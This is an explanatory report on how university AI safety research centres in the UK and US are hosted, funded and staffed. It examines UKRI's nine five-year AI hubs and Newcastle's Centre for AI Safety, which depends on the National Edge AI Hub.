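# University research centres for AI safety: how they are organised, funded and sustained

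## What a university research centre is and who pays for it

University research centres for AI safety are named groups of academics, research staff and students who study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Oxford opened one of the earliest in 2005, and universities in the United Kingdom and the United States have since set up many more. They work alongside the safety teams of AI companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Few have a permanent budget, and most depend on fixed-term grants, gifts and contracts. Who funds a centre and when that funding ends therefore largely determine whom it can employ and how long it lasts.

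### The centre and its host

A research centre usually has no legal personality, so it cannot employ anyone, sign a contract or hold a bank account. Its host university does these things for it. *R2B contracts* (Anderson, Coblitz and colleagues, 2025), a guide to agreements between universities and businesses, describes what kind of legal body the host is. Most of the older research universities in Britain are corporations under a royal charter. American research universities are typically non-profit corporations or part of a state government. Most universities in both countries are charities or tax-exempt bodies and must act for the public benefit, a duty that covers everything a centre does in their name.

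A centre can do little by itself, as university rules on signing contracts show. At the University of Exeter, every agreement must be in the university's name and signed by the registrar or another authorised officer, even when an outside body has addressed the letter to an individual academic. The University of Cambridge's *Contracts* guidance likewise states that researchers should never sign a research contract themselves.

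Universities decide internally whether to set up a centre. Under Loughborough University's *Procedures for the Establishment and Designation of Research Groupings*, a research group needs only a dean's support, while anything called a "centre" or "institute" needs formal approval. The University of Warwick reviews its centres every year and has a checklist for closing inactive ones. A university can also close an active centre, as Oxford did with its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.

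The director normally holds a post, independent of the centre, in a department such as computer science, engineering or philosophy, and often teaches there. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research in the United Kingdom, names an academic as "grant holder", responsible for the project's intellectual leadership, but makes its agreement with the university, which is accountable for the money. If a director with a grant moves to another university, UKRI's standard terms allow the grant to be transferred only if both universities agree in writing and UKRI approves.

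### What counts as AI safety

Universities use the phrase "AI safety" for different kinds of work. Some centres study catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of very capable systems or using them to build weapons. The Future of Humanity Institute did this, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley still does. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York works on assurance, which means building an argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use. The system might be a self-driving vehicle or a medical device that recommends a treatment. Other groups study how reliably machine-learning models behave in unfamiliar conditions, or how to defend them against attackers.

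A centre's label affects which funders its director can approach. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that pays for most British computing research, can readily fund a method for checking a vehicle's software. It would be much harder to persuade EPSRC to fund a philosophical study of human extinction, and private donors have paid for much of that work. Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity concerned with engineering safety, supports the York centre. Funders also use different terms. UKRI called its two large national programmes in this area Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and Responsible AI UK, and a group could probably do much the same testing under either name, or under "safety". The boundaries between councils may matter less in future, because UKRI's *2026 budget allocations* (2026) sets out plans for a single UKRI-wide programme in each field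 where several councils have a significant interest, including AI.

### The kinds of income

British academics usually look first to research council grants for funding. In an open competition, applicants choose the question and other academics judge the proposals. In a targeted call, UKRI picks the theme and applicants fit their projects to it. Most large AI awards come from targeted calls. An ordinary project lasts roughly three to five years. Hubs, which are multi-university programmes led by one university on a fixed-length national grant, can last longer, though UKRI's AI hubs have five years. *Ten-year budgets can boost national R&D aims* (Gottlieb and Davis, 2025) cites manufacturing hubs with seven years of EPSRC funding and Medical Research Council centres with fourteen, subject to renewal halfway. Council grants pay most of a project's overheads, meaning its share of the university's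 building and administration costs. American federal grants also pay overheads, at a percentage that each university negotiates with the government.

Foundations, which are charities that give money away, set their own priorities and then invite proposals or approach a researcher they already know. Their grants commonly last one to five years. Foundations can move faster than a research council and fund a subject that no council yet recognises, but their grants often don't cover a university's overheads in full. Many British charities pay for the researchers and little else, and American foundations often cap overheads at a modest percentage of the award.

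A gift leaves the university freer, because the donor chooses the subject, perhaps by funding a professorship or a named centre, but leaves the research questions to the academics. The money eventually runs out, though, and it seldom includes anything for overheads. With an endowment, the university invests the capital and spends only a small share each year. At a typical rate of 4 per cent, a centre that costs £1 million a year needs an endowment of £25 million, which is why so few centres have one. The Office for Students' *Annual TRAC 2024-25* (2026), the official account of what university activities cost, reports £103 million in new endowments and £149 million in new donations for research across the UK, together about 2 per cent of research income.

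Contract research is work for a paying customer under terms that fix the task, the price and the rights to the results. The customer chooses the question, and a contract may last only a few months. Charity law limits what research a university can sell. Anderson and colleagues explain that the Charity Commission expects a university to do research for the public benefit and to share the useful knowledge it produces, so a university will resist a company that wants to veto publication. Under a common compromise, the company can read a paper before publication, remove its own confidential information and delay the paper for about three months while it files a patent. A company that wants lasting secrecy can hire the academic as a private consultant or go to a commercial research firm.

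In principle the customer also pays the full cost, including overheads, and sometimes a surplus. British universities have a legal reason to charge the full cost, because undercharging a company can count as a public subsidy under the Subsidy Control Act 2022. American universities that discount overheads for companies may put at risk the overhead rate they get from the government. In practice, how much a company pays still depends on how hard it bargains.

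In a company-sponsored laboratory, one firm pays for a group of researchers and students over several years, often around five. The company and university usually agree the programme through a joint committee, so the academics have more say than under a contract for a single task. The two sides also negotiate overheads. Part of the company's contribution may be in kind, such as staff time, data or access to computers. This can be very valuable to researchers who could not otherwise get the data, but it does not cover the university's running costs, such as heating.

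The university uses its own funds to pay the director's salary and some studentships, and to support the centre between grants. Managers decide how much a centre gets and can change the amount at the next budget. The University of Essex's *Policy and Procedures for Approving and Monitoring Research Institutes and Centres* (2022) separates centres that answer to an outside funder from those in which the university has made a "strategic investment". Universities get this money partly from a recurrent government grant for research, worth £2.5 billion across the UK in 2024-25, and partly from surpluses from other activities. The university already bears the centre's overheads, so it makes no separate payment for them.

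### Full economic cost

Since 2005 British universities have priced research at full economic cost, which includes staff time, buildings, administration and an allowance for renewing infrastructure. UKRI normally pays 80 per cent of this cost.

Suppose a project has a full economic cost of £1 million. Researchers hired for the work, with their travel and computing, account for £550,000. Another £150,000 covers a share of the director's salary and of the laboratories and offices. The remaining £300,000 is the project's share of the cost of the library, finance office, personnel department and so on. UKRI pays £800,000 and requires the university to commit the other £200,000 before the project starts.

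Some of the £200,000 is not new spending, because the university already had the director and the building. One such project may have little effect on a university with room to spare, but winning many grants can strain its budget. Ten projects would bring in £8 million and require another £2 million from elsewhere, while new staff would fill the spare offices and administrators would have no time left for more work.

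The 80 per cent is also a share of the applicants' estimated cost. If pay rises push the true cost of the same project to £1.1 million and the grant stays at £800,000, the university's part grows to £300,000 and the funder covers only 73 per cent. UKRI does allow for inflation, but at a rate it sets in advance. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2025) also blames applicants, some of whom trim the staff time in their bids to fit a budget limit or look more competitive. Universities sometimes offer extra money to look more competitive too, which lowers the funder's share again. UKRI's *Research financial sustainability* (2026) repeats that the funder does not expect such matched funding by default, and a UKRI position statement asks applicants to stop understating what their research costs.

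Official figures for 2024-25, covering 150 UK institutions, show how far income fell short of full economic cost for each kind of sponsor.

| Who paid for the research | Full economic cost (£ million) | Income (£ million) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research councils | 4,371 | 3,063 | 70.1% |
| Other UK government departments | 2,269 | 1,802 | 79.4% |
| UK charities | 2,465 | 1,379 | 55.9% |
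| Industry, overseas charities and other sources | 2,059 | 1,547 | 75.2% |
| European Union bodies | 619 | 345 | 55.7% |
| Training of research students | 3,675 | 1,630 | 44.4% |
| The university itself | 3,647 | 580 | 15.9% |
| All research, including the recurrent grant | 19,104 | 12,806 | 67.0% |

On these averages, £1 million of research for a British charity leaves the university about £440,000 short, more than twice the gap in the UKRI example. American foundations are important to centres working on catastrophic risk, but the table doesn't show what share of research costs they cover because the Office for Students groups overseas charities with industry.

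The overall rate rose slightly from 66.3 per cent the year before, almost entirely because the method changed. Under the old method, it would have been 66.4 per cent. The longer trend is downward. In England and Northern Ireland, the rate has fallen from a peak of 77.8 per cent in 2010-11 to 66.6 per cent.

The £6.3 billion gap overstates the cash loss, because full economic cost includes a margin for future investment, which comes to about 7 per cent of costs across all university activities. Without a margin of that size, universities would still have recovered only a little over 70 per cent of what they spent on research. The figures also miss some costs. *Invisible Obligations* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2026) looks beyond project budgets to hidden costs, including the cost of applying for funding.

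Teaching covers much of the shortfall. Universities made a surplus of £4.1 billion in 2024-25 on students whom the state does not fund, most of them from overseas. King's College London's *Understanding universities' costs* (2025) describes how universities therefore balance secure income against activities with higher margins that may not last. In England and Northern Ireland, for example, the number of taught postgraduates from outside the UK fell by 14.7 per cent in 2024-25. A centre with a healthy grant can therefore get into difficulty because its host university has recruited too few master's students in business or engineering.

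### Fixed-term jobs and the end of a grant

Jobs funded by a fixed-term grant tend to end when the grant does. UKRI makes the university "wholly responsible" for the staff on a grant and does not let it use the money for work outside the grant period. UKRI can also end a grant early, on reasonable notice, and will not pay for any resulting redundancies. A university that gives a researcher a permanent job on a three-year grant therefore takes a risk that the funder does not share.

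Sahin (2026), in *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce*, found that 64 per cent of research-only staff in UK universities were on fixed-term contracts in 2024-25, while 94 per cent of academics who both teach and do research had open-ended ones. In a typical centre, the director teaches and does research, but most of the people who run the experiments are research-only staff. Those who join late can be even less secure, since a researcher hired in the fourth year of a five-year programme may get a contract of eighteen months.

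Employment law gives fixed-term staff some protection. According to the CIPD, the professional body for personnel managers, an employee becomes permanent after four years of successive fixed-term contracts unless the employer can objectively justify another. Letting a fixed-term contract run out counts as a dismissal, according to the UK government's guidance *Unfair dismissal rights*, and from 1 January 2027 staff will be able to claim unfair dismissal after six months' service instead of two years. But the end of a grant can be a fair reason for redundancy if the university follows a proper procedure. A permanent contract gives a researcher notice, redundancy pay and perhaps early access to other vacancies, but it does not replace the grant. The 64 per cent therefore probably understates how many research jobs depend on temporary money.

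Gottlieb and Davis, who work on research policy at University College London, argue that short contracts push talented people out of universities and that longer awards would let centres offer longer jobs. They concede that such awards would probably come with stage gates (reviews a project must pass before the rest of its money is released), and nobody could promise a job beyond the next review.

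UKRI's standard research grants do not normally cover a doctoral student's costs, so the stipend comes from a separate training grant, a company or the university. A doctorate can therefore outlast the project around it. Even if the supervisor stays, the student may lose the postdoctoral researchers who gave much of the daily help.

When a grant ends, the university has three months to submit a final statement of spending, and UKRI takes back any unspent money. If the statement is late, UKRI recovers a fifth of what the university spent, and after six months it recovers all of it. Grant extensions bring no extra money. Since April 2026, they cannot exceed six months in total, except for staffing reasons such as illness or parental leave.

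When a grant ends, equipment generally stays where it is. Data should survive too, because UKRI requires the grant holder to manage and share them under its data policies, and a public archive can keep a finished dataset at little cost. The rights to software belong to whoever created it, usually the university, unless the parties agree otherwise. But software needs more upkeep than data, and the grant cannot pay anyone to fix faults or update the code after the end date. A tool for testing AI models may stop being useful within a year or two if nobody adapts it to new models. UKRI also expects reports on the project's results for some years afterwards, and the university may have to compile them without the people who did the work.

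## UKRI's AI research hubs: the terms of a five-year national grant

On 6 February 2024 UKRI announced nine AI research hubs, funded with £80 million from EPSRC. Each hub had to start by 1 February 2024 and is funded for 60 months, so all nine grants will end by 31 January 2029. UKRI has ruled out extensions in almost all circumstances. It has not said whether any hub will get more money afterwards, so the universities have to make hiring decisions without knowing.

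### The nine hubs

Three hubs work on the mathematics underlying AI, and six apply AI to real-world data or to science and engineering. UKRI's *£100m boost in AI research will propel transformative innovations* counts eight lead universities for the nine hubs, because Bristol and Edinburgh each lead two and Liverpool shares one with Imperial College London.

| Hub | Lead university | Group | Subject |
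|---|---|---|---|
| Erlangen AI Hub | Oxford | Mathematical foundations | Geometry, topology and probability as a basis for AI methods |
| ProbAI | Lancaster | Mathematical foundations | Probability and measures of uncertainty within AI methods |
| INFORMED-AI | Bristol | Mathematical foundations | Information theory for AI spread across many machines |
| AI for Collective Intelligence | Bristol | Real data | Live data on health, pandemics, cities, finance and the environment |
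| CHAI | Edinburgh | Real data | Cause and effect in healthcare data |
| National Edge AI Hub | Newcastle | Real data | Cyber attacks and poor data in AI that runs outside data centres |
| AI Hub in Generative Models | University College London (UCL) | Real data | Tools for building responsible generative models |
| AIchemy | Liverpool and Imperial | Science and engineering | Chemical discovery with AI and robots |
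| APRIL | Edinburgh | Science and engineering | Electronic materials and microchip design |

Applicants for the six applied hubs had to choose between a competition for real data and one for science and engineering. EPSRC shortlisted at least eight bids in science and engineering (EPSRC, 2023), of which only AIchemy and APRIL became hubs. The losing bids included proposals on new materials, buildings in very large cities and machine learning for science in general. UKRI allowed the winners to recruit researchers from failed bids later.

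None of the hubs has "safety" in its title or lists catastrophic risk among its main aims. The National Edge AI Hub comes closest to working on safety in the broader sense of making systems reliable and secure. Edge AI runs on phones, cameras, vehicles and drones, outside the protection of a data centre. Awdry (2026) spoke to the hub's director, Rajiv Ranjan, for *Inside the National Edge AI Hub* and reports that its researchers look for extreme failures and define warning signals for operators to monitor. They also work with an AI Safety Lab and with companies to test selected models in isolation for bugs and safety problems.

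Several other hubs do work related to AI safety. The UCL hub aims to make generative models more reliable and trustworthy, according to Erlangen AI Hub's *EPSRC AI hubs*, and CHAI wants medical AI whose reasoning people can follow. ProbAI's measures of uncertainty could help users judge when not to trust a model's answer. UKRI's call for the foundations hubs listed interpretability, verifiability and robustness as examples of suitable problems, but applicants could choose others. AIchemy and APRIL mainly aim to speed up discovery and design. Not all of the £80 million should therefore be counted as spending on AI safety, and UKRI's announcement doesn't include a breakdown that would show the safety share.

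### What the grant pays for

The terms come from two funding calls. For the six applied hubs, UKRI's *Artificial intelligence hubs for real data and for scientific and engineering research* capped each hub's full economic cost at £12 million, of which EPSRC pays 80 per cent. A hub at the cap gets £9.6 million, and its universities have to find the other £2.4 million. Awdry describes the Newcastle hub's grant as £12 million from EPSRC, but that figure looks like the full economic cost.

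The foundations hubs are smaller. UKRI's *Mathematical and computational foundations of artificial intelligence* offered each hub £6 million to £8 million, which represents the 80 per cent of costs that EPSRC pays. The total available was about £20 million, so three hubs could not all have received the maximum.

The partner universities share this money. Lancaster University's *ProbAI* records £2,133,522 from EPSRC for Lancaster, which leads the hub. Since no foundations hub could get less than £6 million, Lancaster probably holds little more than a third of the grant, and the rest goes to Bristol, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Manchester and Warwick. Each university employs its own researchers and will decide separately what happens to them when the grant ends, so Lancaster could not keep the whole hub going by itself.

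Much of the spending goes on staff, including some posts that UKRI requires. Every hub needs a full-time manager, and the applied hubs also need a full-time business engagement manager. At least one paid member of staff must be responsible for equality, diversity and inclusion, though not necessarily full time. UKRI also warned directors that a hub would take up more of their time than a standard grant. These arrangements make sense for a programme spread over six or twelve universities, but they also tie the administrators' jobs to the same end date. The hub manager would normally help to prepare a bid for follow-on funding (money won from other sources on the strength of an earlier grant), but that bid needs writing in 2028, when a manager whose contract ends in January 2029 has good reason to look for another job.

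A hub leaves few physical assets behind, because UKRI capped larger items of equipment at £400,000 and told applicants to use local or national computers where possible. This avoids buying machines that nobody can afford to run after 2029. The hub's main assets are therefore its staff, software, data and contacts.

UKRI expected companies and public bodies to contribute substantially, in cash or in kind, but set no minimum, so reviewers had to use their own judgment about how strong the partnerships were. It suggested that partners might endow professorships, top up academic salaries or host researchers in their own facilities. An endowed chair could outlast the grant by decades, while hosting a researcher usually helps only while someone else pays the salary.

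Neither call made a plan for the period after the grant a condition of funding or a selection criterion. UKRI also did not accept letters of support from the host universities, because it wanted applications to focus on the hub rather than on individual universities, which is understandable in a national programme. Directors could describe university support in a cover letter, but only UKRI staff would see it. As a result, no host had to promise publicly to keep anything open after January 2029.

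### The timetable

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 8 June 2023 | Universities submit full proposals |
| 1 February 2024 | Latest start date for every hub |
| 1 May 2024 | The university confirms that all partners have signed a collaboration agreement, or reports progress |
| 1 August 2024 | The hub has set its objectives and performance measures |
| Twice a year | The hub reports progress and spending to UKRI |
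| At least once a year | An independent advisory board meets, normally with a member whom UKRI appoints |
| 1 February 2026 | Last start date for a three-year job that the grant pays for in full |
| 1 February 2027 | Last start date for a two-year job on the same terms |
| 31 January 2029 | Grants end |
| 30 April 2029 | Universities submit final statements of spending |

UKRI announced the winners five days after the latest start date. It let universities charge earlier spending to the grant if they already had an offer letter, but few could have recruited a full team by then, because academic recruitment takes months and researchers from abroad may also need visas. A hub that filled most of its posts in August 2024 had already used a tenth of its grant period.

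Within the first three months, the partners also had to agree how to divide the money, who would own the results and who could exploit them commercially. If they made too little progress, UKRI could take action under its general grant conditions. An early agreement prevents later disputes and stops a partner from leaving with software that the others need. But reaching it took up the directors' attention while they were also recruiting.

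The performance measures were due after six months, so the leadership team had to choose them before many of the researchers had arrived. UKRI asked for measures of "key outputs and outcomes" against a baseline. Within five years, a hub can count papers, partners and events more easily than it can show that a hospital or carmaker is using safer AI, and directors may have chosen their measures for that reason. UKRI can suspend payments if a hub reports late or if its project officer, the member of UKRI staff who oversees the grant, finds the reports unacceptable. The advisory board brings in academics, companies and policy officials, and gives UKRI a regular view of the hub from inside.

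Each hub must follow an agreed spending profile for each year and tell UKRI at once about any variation of more than 5 per cent of that year's funding. For a hub with £9.6 million spread evenly over five years, 5 per cent is £96,000, roughly what one postdoctoral researcher costs for a year with overheads, so one or two unfilled posts could trigger the rule. UKRI may agree to move unspent money into a later year, but it told universities not to assume so, because the decision also depends on spending across related grants. A hub that recruits slowly at the start can therefore lose some of its funding.

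UKRI is stricter about extending the hubs than ordinary grants. It will extend a hub only in exceptional circumstances in line with the Equality Act 2010, the British law against discrimination. A late delivery or a slow start does not qualify. UKRI will not pay for cost overruns, so the universities must cover any shortfall from other sources.

### Hiring towards a fixed end

The end date began to restrict hiring after two years. A researcher who started a three-year job on 1 February 2026 could finish it on the last day of the grant. Anyone who starts on the same terms a year later needs another source of pay for the final twelve months, such as another grant, a company or the university's own funds. A hub can fully fund a job that starts in January 2027 for at most 25 months.

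Suppose a hub hired a researcher in August 2024 on a three-year contract. The contract would end in August 2027, 18 months before the hub does. If the budget allows, the director can extend it to January 2029, which gives the researcher four and a half years in all. If the researcher leaves instead, the director has to advertise an 18-month job, and only a year of it may remain by the time a successor starts. A good candidate with a longer offer elsewhere will probably accept the longer one.

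Directors can partly plan around this. They can put more of the budget into the early years if UKRI agrees to the spending profile, give existing staff longer contracts at the start, or move money to a partner university that already employs someone suitable. UKRI explicitly lets the hubs reallocate funds between partners and take up new lines of research. None of these methods provides jobs after January 2029, but they reduce the number of very short posts in the final years.

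The grant cannot pay for doctoral studentships, and UKRI lets students with other funding join a hub only if its essential research does not depend on them. A four-year doctorate that began in October 2025 will end eight months after the hub, so this rule keeps the programme from having to wait for a thesis. UKRI's *Artificial intelligence and robotics theme* describes a separate £117 million for twelve doctoral training centres in AI, which will train about 900 students over eight years. The AI Hub in Generative Models tells prospective students that it neither offers nor funds PhD study, although current students can apply for research support jobs on its projects. Newcastle involves master's and doctoral students in projects with companies.

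The applied hubs could also ask for a flexible fund of up to £1 million that they did not have to tie to named projects at the start. They can spend it on work with small companies, turning research into usable tools, new partners or problems that nobody foresaw in 2023. This flexibility is useful because the leading models change several times within a five-year grant. The fund can also pay for short projects in a hub's last years, since a project of nine or twelve months can start in 2028 and still finish in time. But it is at most one-twelfth of the maximum budget, so it cannot support many people for long.

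### What the hubs had done by late 2026

The hubs passed their halfway point at the end of July 2026. Growth is clearest at the Newcastle hub. UKRI's original announcement in 2024 listed twelve universities, including Newcastle. Awdry counts fifteen, and mentions York's robotics laboratories and Nottingham Trent's work on medical imaging; neither university was on the 2024 list. The hub keeps a catalogue of its members' facilities so that a company can find, for example, a place to test an autonomous vehicle. The hub estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its effort goes into academic excellence and skills, including new training in AI safety and security.

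The UCL hub has funded people outside its own group. AI Hub in Generative Models' *Universities awarded £400,000 to build datasets shaping the future of AI* lists four projects, at Northumbria, Queen Mary, Sheffield and UCL, and only UCL belongs to the original partnership. Northumbria is building a benchmark for language models in space operations, where a wrong answer about a satellite's position could contribute to a collision. Sheffield's project tests how well models handle evidence in professional documents. Datasets like these may be among the programme's more durable results, since other researchers can use them after the hub has closed. The hub's *Live projects board* refers to dozens of projects, some still looking for collaborators.

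In 2026, APRIL, the electronics hub, took eleven summer interns from the UK and Turkey for eight weeks of research. It also advertised a national competition in which doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers explain their work to the public in three-minute videos.

This is evidence of activity, nearly all of it from the hubs themselves. It gives little indication of whether a hospital, chip designer or vehicle operator now has safer or better AI because of the grants. UKRI does not appear to have published a mid-term review of the hubs, and neither call scheduled one. The twice-yearly reports go to a project officer, so UKRI may know much more about which hubs are doing well than do the researchers whose jobs depend on its judgement.

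The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, has had a more public assessment. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. In 2023 UKRI expected all the hubs to have or develop links with the Turing. With its narrower mission, the institute now seems less likely to host hub work on chemistry or healthcare after 2029.

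### After January 2029

In February 2026, UKRI published a strategic framework for AI with goals for 2031. In it, UKRI promises to fund "agile, interconnected critical mass investments", and it had also described the hubs as "critical mass investments" in its 2023 call. A second round of hubs would fit the framework easily. Safety research would too, because UKRI lists assurance, safety and explainability among the technical work it intends to support. But the framework does not mention the existing hubs or commit UKRI to renewing them, and UKRI could meet the same goals through new organisations.

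The framework also promised a delivery plan "shortly", but a separate plan for AI does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. In July UKRI published a delivery plan for the whole organisation, with a short passage on AI. In that passage, UKRI names its new Fundamental AI Research Labs as a key investment but does not mention the hubs. This omission is weak evidence against the hubs, since UKRI (2026) presents the plan as a set of examples, not a full account of its work. UKRI also says that the directors of its new priority programmes, which include AI, will make the best use of existing investments and finalise further plans during the year.

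UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* offers new labs 18 months of funding, with a stage gate before the rest of a six-year programme. SES's *£60m investment backs next generation of UK AI research* reports that UCL, which already leads the generative models hub, will lead one of these labs. A university with a hub can evidently win other large awards, but only through a new competition for a different programme.

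UKRI's budget gives more ground for optimism. UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* sets out the following sums, in millions of pounds.

| Budget line | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research for government and social priorities | 143 | 254 | 340 | 397 |
| Support for AI companies | 101 | 109 | 115 | 127 |
| EPSRC research that applicants propose, in all subjects | 292 | 294 | 288 | 295 |

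UKRI's funding for AI research nearly triples in three years, while its total budget grows by about 8 per cent. Including support for companies, AI gets about £1.6 billion over the four years. *UKRI AI Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, calls AI UKRI's biggest area of targeted investment for the period.

The nine hubs together cost EPSRC an average of £16 million a year. That would be about 11 per cent of the AI research budget line in 2026-27 but only 4 per cent in 2029-30, the first full financial year after the hubs close. UKRI could therefore afford to renew all nine at their present size.

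UKRI can afford the hubs, but that does not commit it to funding them. It describes its budget figures as a guide and says it will move money during the period as opportunities arise. The AI line includes work that UKRI does for the government's science department, and the amounts may change as plans develop. UKRI does not say how much will go to universities or to hubs. It also intends to run fewer, more focused activities, which could mean fewer and larger awards. When the budget came out, Paul Howarth, president-elect of the Institute of Physics, told Times Higher Education that the plans would raise uncertainty among researchers, who had yet to hear what the priorities would mean in practice (*UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*, 2025).

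A second round might also come with different terms. UKRI now aims for an average of £3 of private investment for every £1 of public money across its targeted programmes and its support for companies. The target does not apply to each award, but it could favour hubs with obvious commercial partners. APRIL, which works with the electronics industry, could contribute to the target more easily than a hub for geometry and topology. Safety work may fall in between, since companies will pay to test their own products but have less reason to pay for methods that help everyone.

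Researchers who lose their hub funding can apply to EPSRC's open competitions, where they would compete with chemists, engineers and mathematicians for grants that typically support a much smaller team. The budget for these competitions is almost flat in cash terms for the whole period, so it will probably shrink after inflation. It dips to £288 million in 2028-29, the year the hubs end.

UKRI's *Future research and innovation funding opportunities* (2026) lists planned calls up to April 2027, and none would renew the AI hubs. A £5 million fund for science and engineering researchers who want to use AI has a maximum award of £195,160, about a fiftieth of what a large hub receives. Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that supports business, plans a £50 million call for consortia working on frontier AI. UKRI still plans to fund some hubs in engineering biology, with up to £15 million each.

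It would be early for an AI hub call to appear on the list, which is incomplete anyway. EPSRC chose its shortlist in May 2023 for hubs that started in February 2024. On the same schedule, it would choose a shortlist for a second round in May 2028, after opening the competition a few months earlier. Existing hubs would probably have to compete against new bidders, and the winners might not know until the last weeks of 2028. A three-year contract for a researcher who joined a hub in February 2025 would end in January 2028, possibly before the call opens.

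## Newcastle's Centre for AI Safety: a university centre resting on a national hub

In October 2025 Newcastle University launched a Centre for AI Safety with little money of its own. It relies mainly on the National Edge AI Hub, one of UKRI's nine AI hubs, which Newcastle leads. Rajiv Ranjan directs both. By the time of the launch, the hub had used a third of its five-year grant.

Newcastle's proposal for its Centre for AI Safety is public, although universities usually decide on new centres in committee and outsiders rarely see the papers. The proposal, dated 17 June 2025, went to the university's Senate, its main academic body. It covers the resources the centre's proposers expected and the objections the faculties raised. A footnote gives the hubs' duration as twice what UKRI's terms allow.

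The centre was still listed as an "AI Safety Institute" on the agenda for Senate's 25 June meeting, in Newcastle University's *Senate* (2025), and the item was for discussion, not decision. On 20 July Newcastle University (2025) reported that it had approved the centre under its present name. The process took less than five weeks from the date on the proposal, while UKRI took eight months to go from full proposals to announcing its hubs. A university can move much faster when it is committing little new money and has no rival bids to compare.

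### The National Edge AI Hub

The hub studies what happens to AI systems when something corrupts the data they depend on. Newcastle University's *Driving transformative innovations with AI research* (2024) calls these events "cyber disturbances" and gives four causes: faults in systems and software, human error, noise injected into the data, and deliberate attacks. The hub concentrates on attacks. It first applied its research to healthcare, transport and energy security.

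Such disturbances are a particular problem for edge AI. A vehicle or a charging point may have to act on a sensor reading before anyone can check it. If the model learns from new data, a false reading can also affect its later decisions. The hub therefore aims to protect both the data and the learning. Awdry reports that companies are wary of systems that keep adapting with little human oversight, because the systems may learn something unsafe. The hub's researchers usually start with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that somebody else has trained, and adapt it to a particular setting. Some partners can also train a model from scratch or change the underlying method.

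The research began before the grant, with the Urban Observatory, a network of thousands of sensors that Newcastle set up around the city and region in 2015. By 2024 the observatory held more than 12 billion observations and was adding over 400 a second. Researchers there found that sending all the data to a distant data centre made it hard to respond in real time, and in 2017 they developed "osmotic computing", in which processing moves between local devices and the cloud as needed. They then studied attacks on charging stations for electric vehicles. By 2021 they had seen similar problems in factories and hospitals, and they brought together the groups that later won the hub.

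Some of the research will probably continue after January 2029, because the senior academics were working on these problems before EPSRC funded the hub and can bid for other grants. The researchers whom the hub hired on fixed-term contracts do not have that security.

Newcastle also holds only part of the money and expertise. Lancaster University's *Edge AI hub receives £500k funding for research into cyber threats* puts Lancaster's share at £500,000, about 5 per cent of the maximum EPSRC could have awarded. Lancaster studies attacks on machine learning and generative AI. Its lead researcher, Peter Garraghan, is also chief executive of Mindgard, a university spin-out that sells security testing for AI. Newcastle's centre can work with people like him through the hub, but it doesn't employ them, and they may have other priorities once the shared grant ends.

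### Three faculties and seven work packages

The centre draws on all three of Newcastle's faculties: Science, Agriculture and Engineering; Medical Sciences; and Humanities and Social Sciences. According to Newcastle University's *The Centre for AI Safety*, it focuses on automated decisions in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, including healthcare, autonomous vehicles, manufacturing and energy. Three of those four were among the hub's first fields.

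The proposers divided the work into seven work packages, or blocks of activity with their own aims:

- robust AI for critical systems such as hospitals and infrastructure
- ethics and governance, including fairness and accountability
- AI in decisions about sustainable development
- the design of systems around the people who use them
- public engagement, education and training
- joint applications for grants
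- measuring the centre's impact and influence on policy

Only the first four packages are mainly research. The package on grants is the most important for the centre's survival, because its members are supposed to win money from UKRI, the European Commission and companies. But a research grant normally pays for a named project, and the university collects the overheads, so a centre can have several well-funded projects and still lack an administrator. European grants could make this worse, because they cover even less of a university's costs than research council grants do.

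Ranjan directs both the centre and the hub, so he knows the hub's partners and can plan the two programmes together. The shared director also gives medical researchers who join the centre a route into a national network. But the hub already takes up much of Ranjan's time, and he now has a second organisation to run. If the centre asks for some of the hub's flexible money, he will be both making the request and deciding it, so the other universities would have good reason to want somebody else to decide.

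### What the centre was promised

The proposal contains an impressive list of resources, most of which the centre would not control.

| Resource | Amount | Type | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of hub staff | A quarter of three posts | In kind | The hub's grant ends in January 2029 |
| Support from the hub | About £200,000 a year | In kind | The same end date |
| The hub's flexible funds | £2.5 million | Access | The hub holds the money and can spend it elsewhere |
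| Laboratory | £150,000 | Cash | For the laboratory only |
| Lenovo, the computer manufacturer | At least £200,000 | Cash or in kind; the centre's page does not specify | Agreed only in principle in June 2025 |
| Research for a Singapore university | Depends on the contracts | Cash | The customer pays for a specified task |

The in-kind support would be worth £1 million over five years. Adding the flexible funds, the laboratory and Lenovo's minimum contribution brings the total to £3.85 million, before any contract research. At most £350,000 of that would be cash for the centre, and only if Lenovo's contribution is entirely in cash, so the total is a poor guide to how many people the centre could hire.

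In-kind support can still be useful, because a new centre would otherwise have to find a salary for someone to organise workshops, prepare bids and answer companies' enquiries. A quarter of each of three posts adds up to three-quarters of a full-time job. However, the hub's grant pays these people to do the hub's work. If they include either of the full-time managers that UKRI requires, the arrangement makes sense only where the centre's work also serves the hub. A joint workshop on safe edge AI would easily qualify, but a campaign to recruit philosophy students might not.

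The £2.5 million is the hardest figure to explain, because it is £1.5 million more than the largest flexible fund that UKRI's call allowed. Newcastle may be counting other uncommitted parts of the hub's budget, or contributions from companies, so the difference is not necessarily an error. But £2.5 million would be more than a quarter of the maximum EPSRC grant of £9.6 million, and the centre's page gives no breakdown.

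The page states only that the centre will "access" the sum, whatever it includes. At least a dozen other universities in the hub may want the same money. The centre could reasonably request money for a nine-month study of a medical model, for example, but not for a researcher's salary beyond January 2029.

### From "agreed in principle" to "secured"

In June 2025 the outside support was "agreed in principle". The centre's page now lists it as "secured" and describes a partnership with Lenovo to establish a "Joint National AI Safety Lab", with the same £200,000 minimum as in the proposal. As of December 2026, the university does not seem to have announced the lab's opening.

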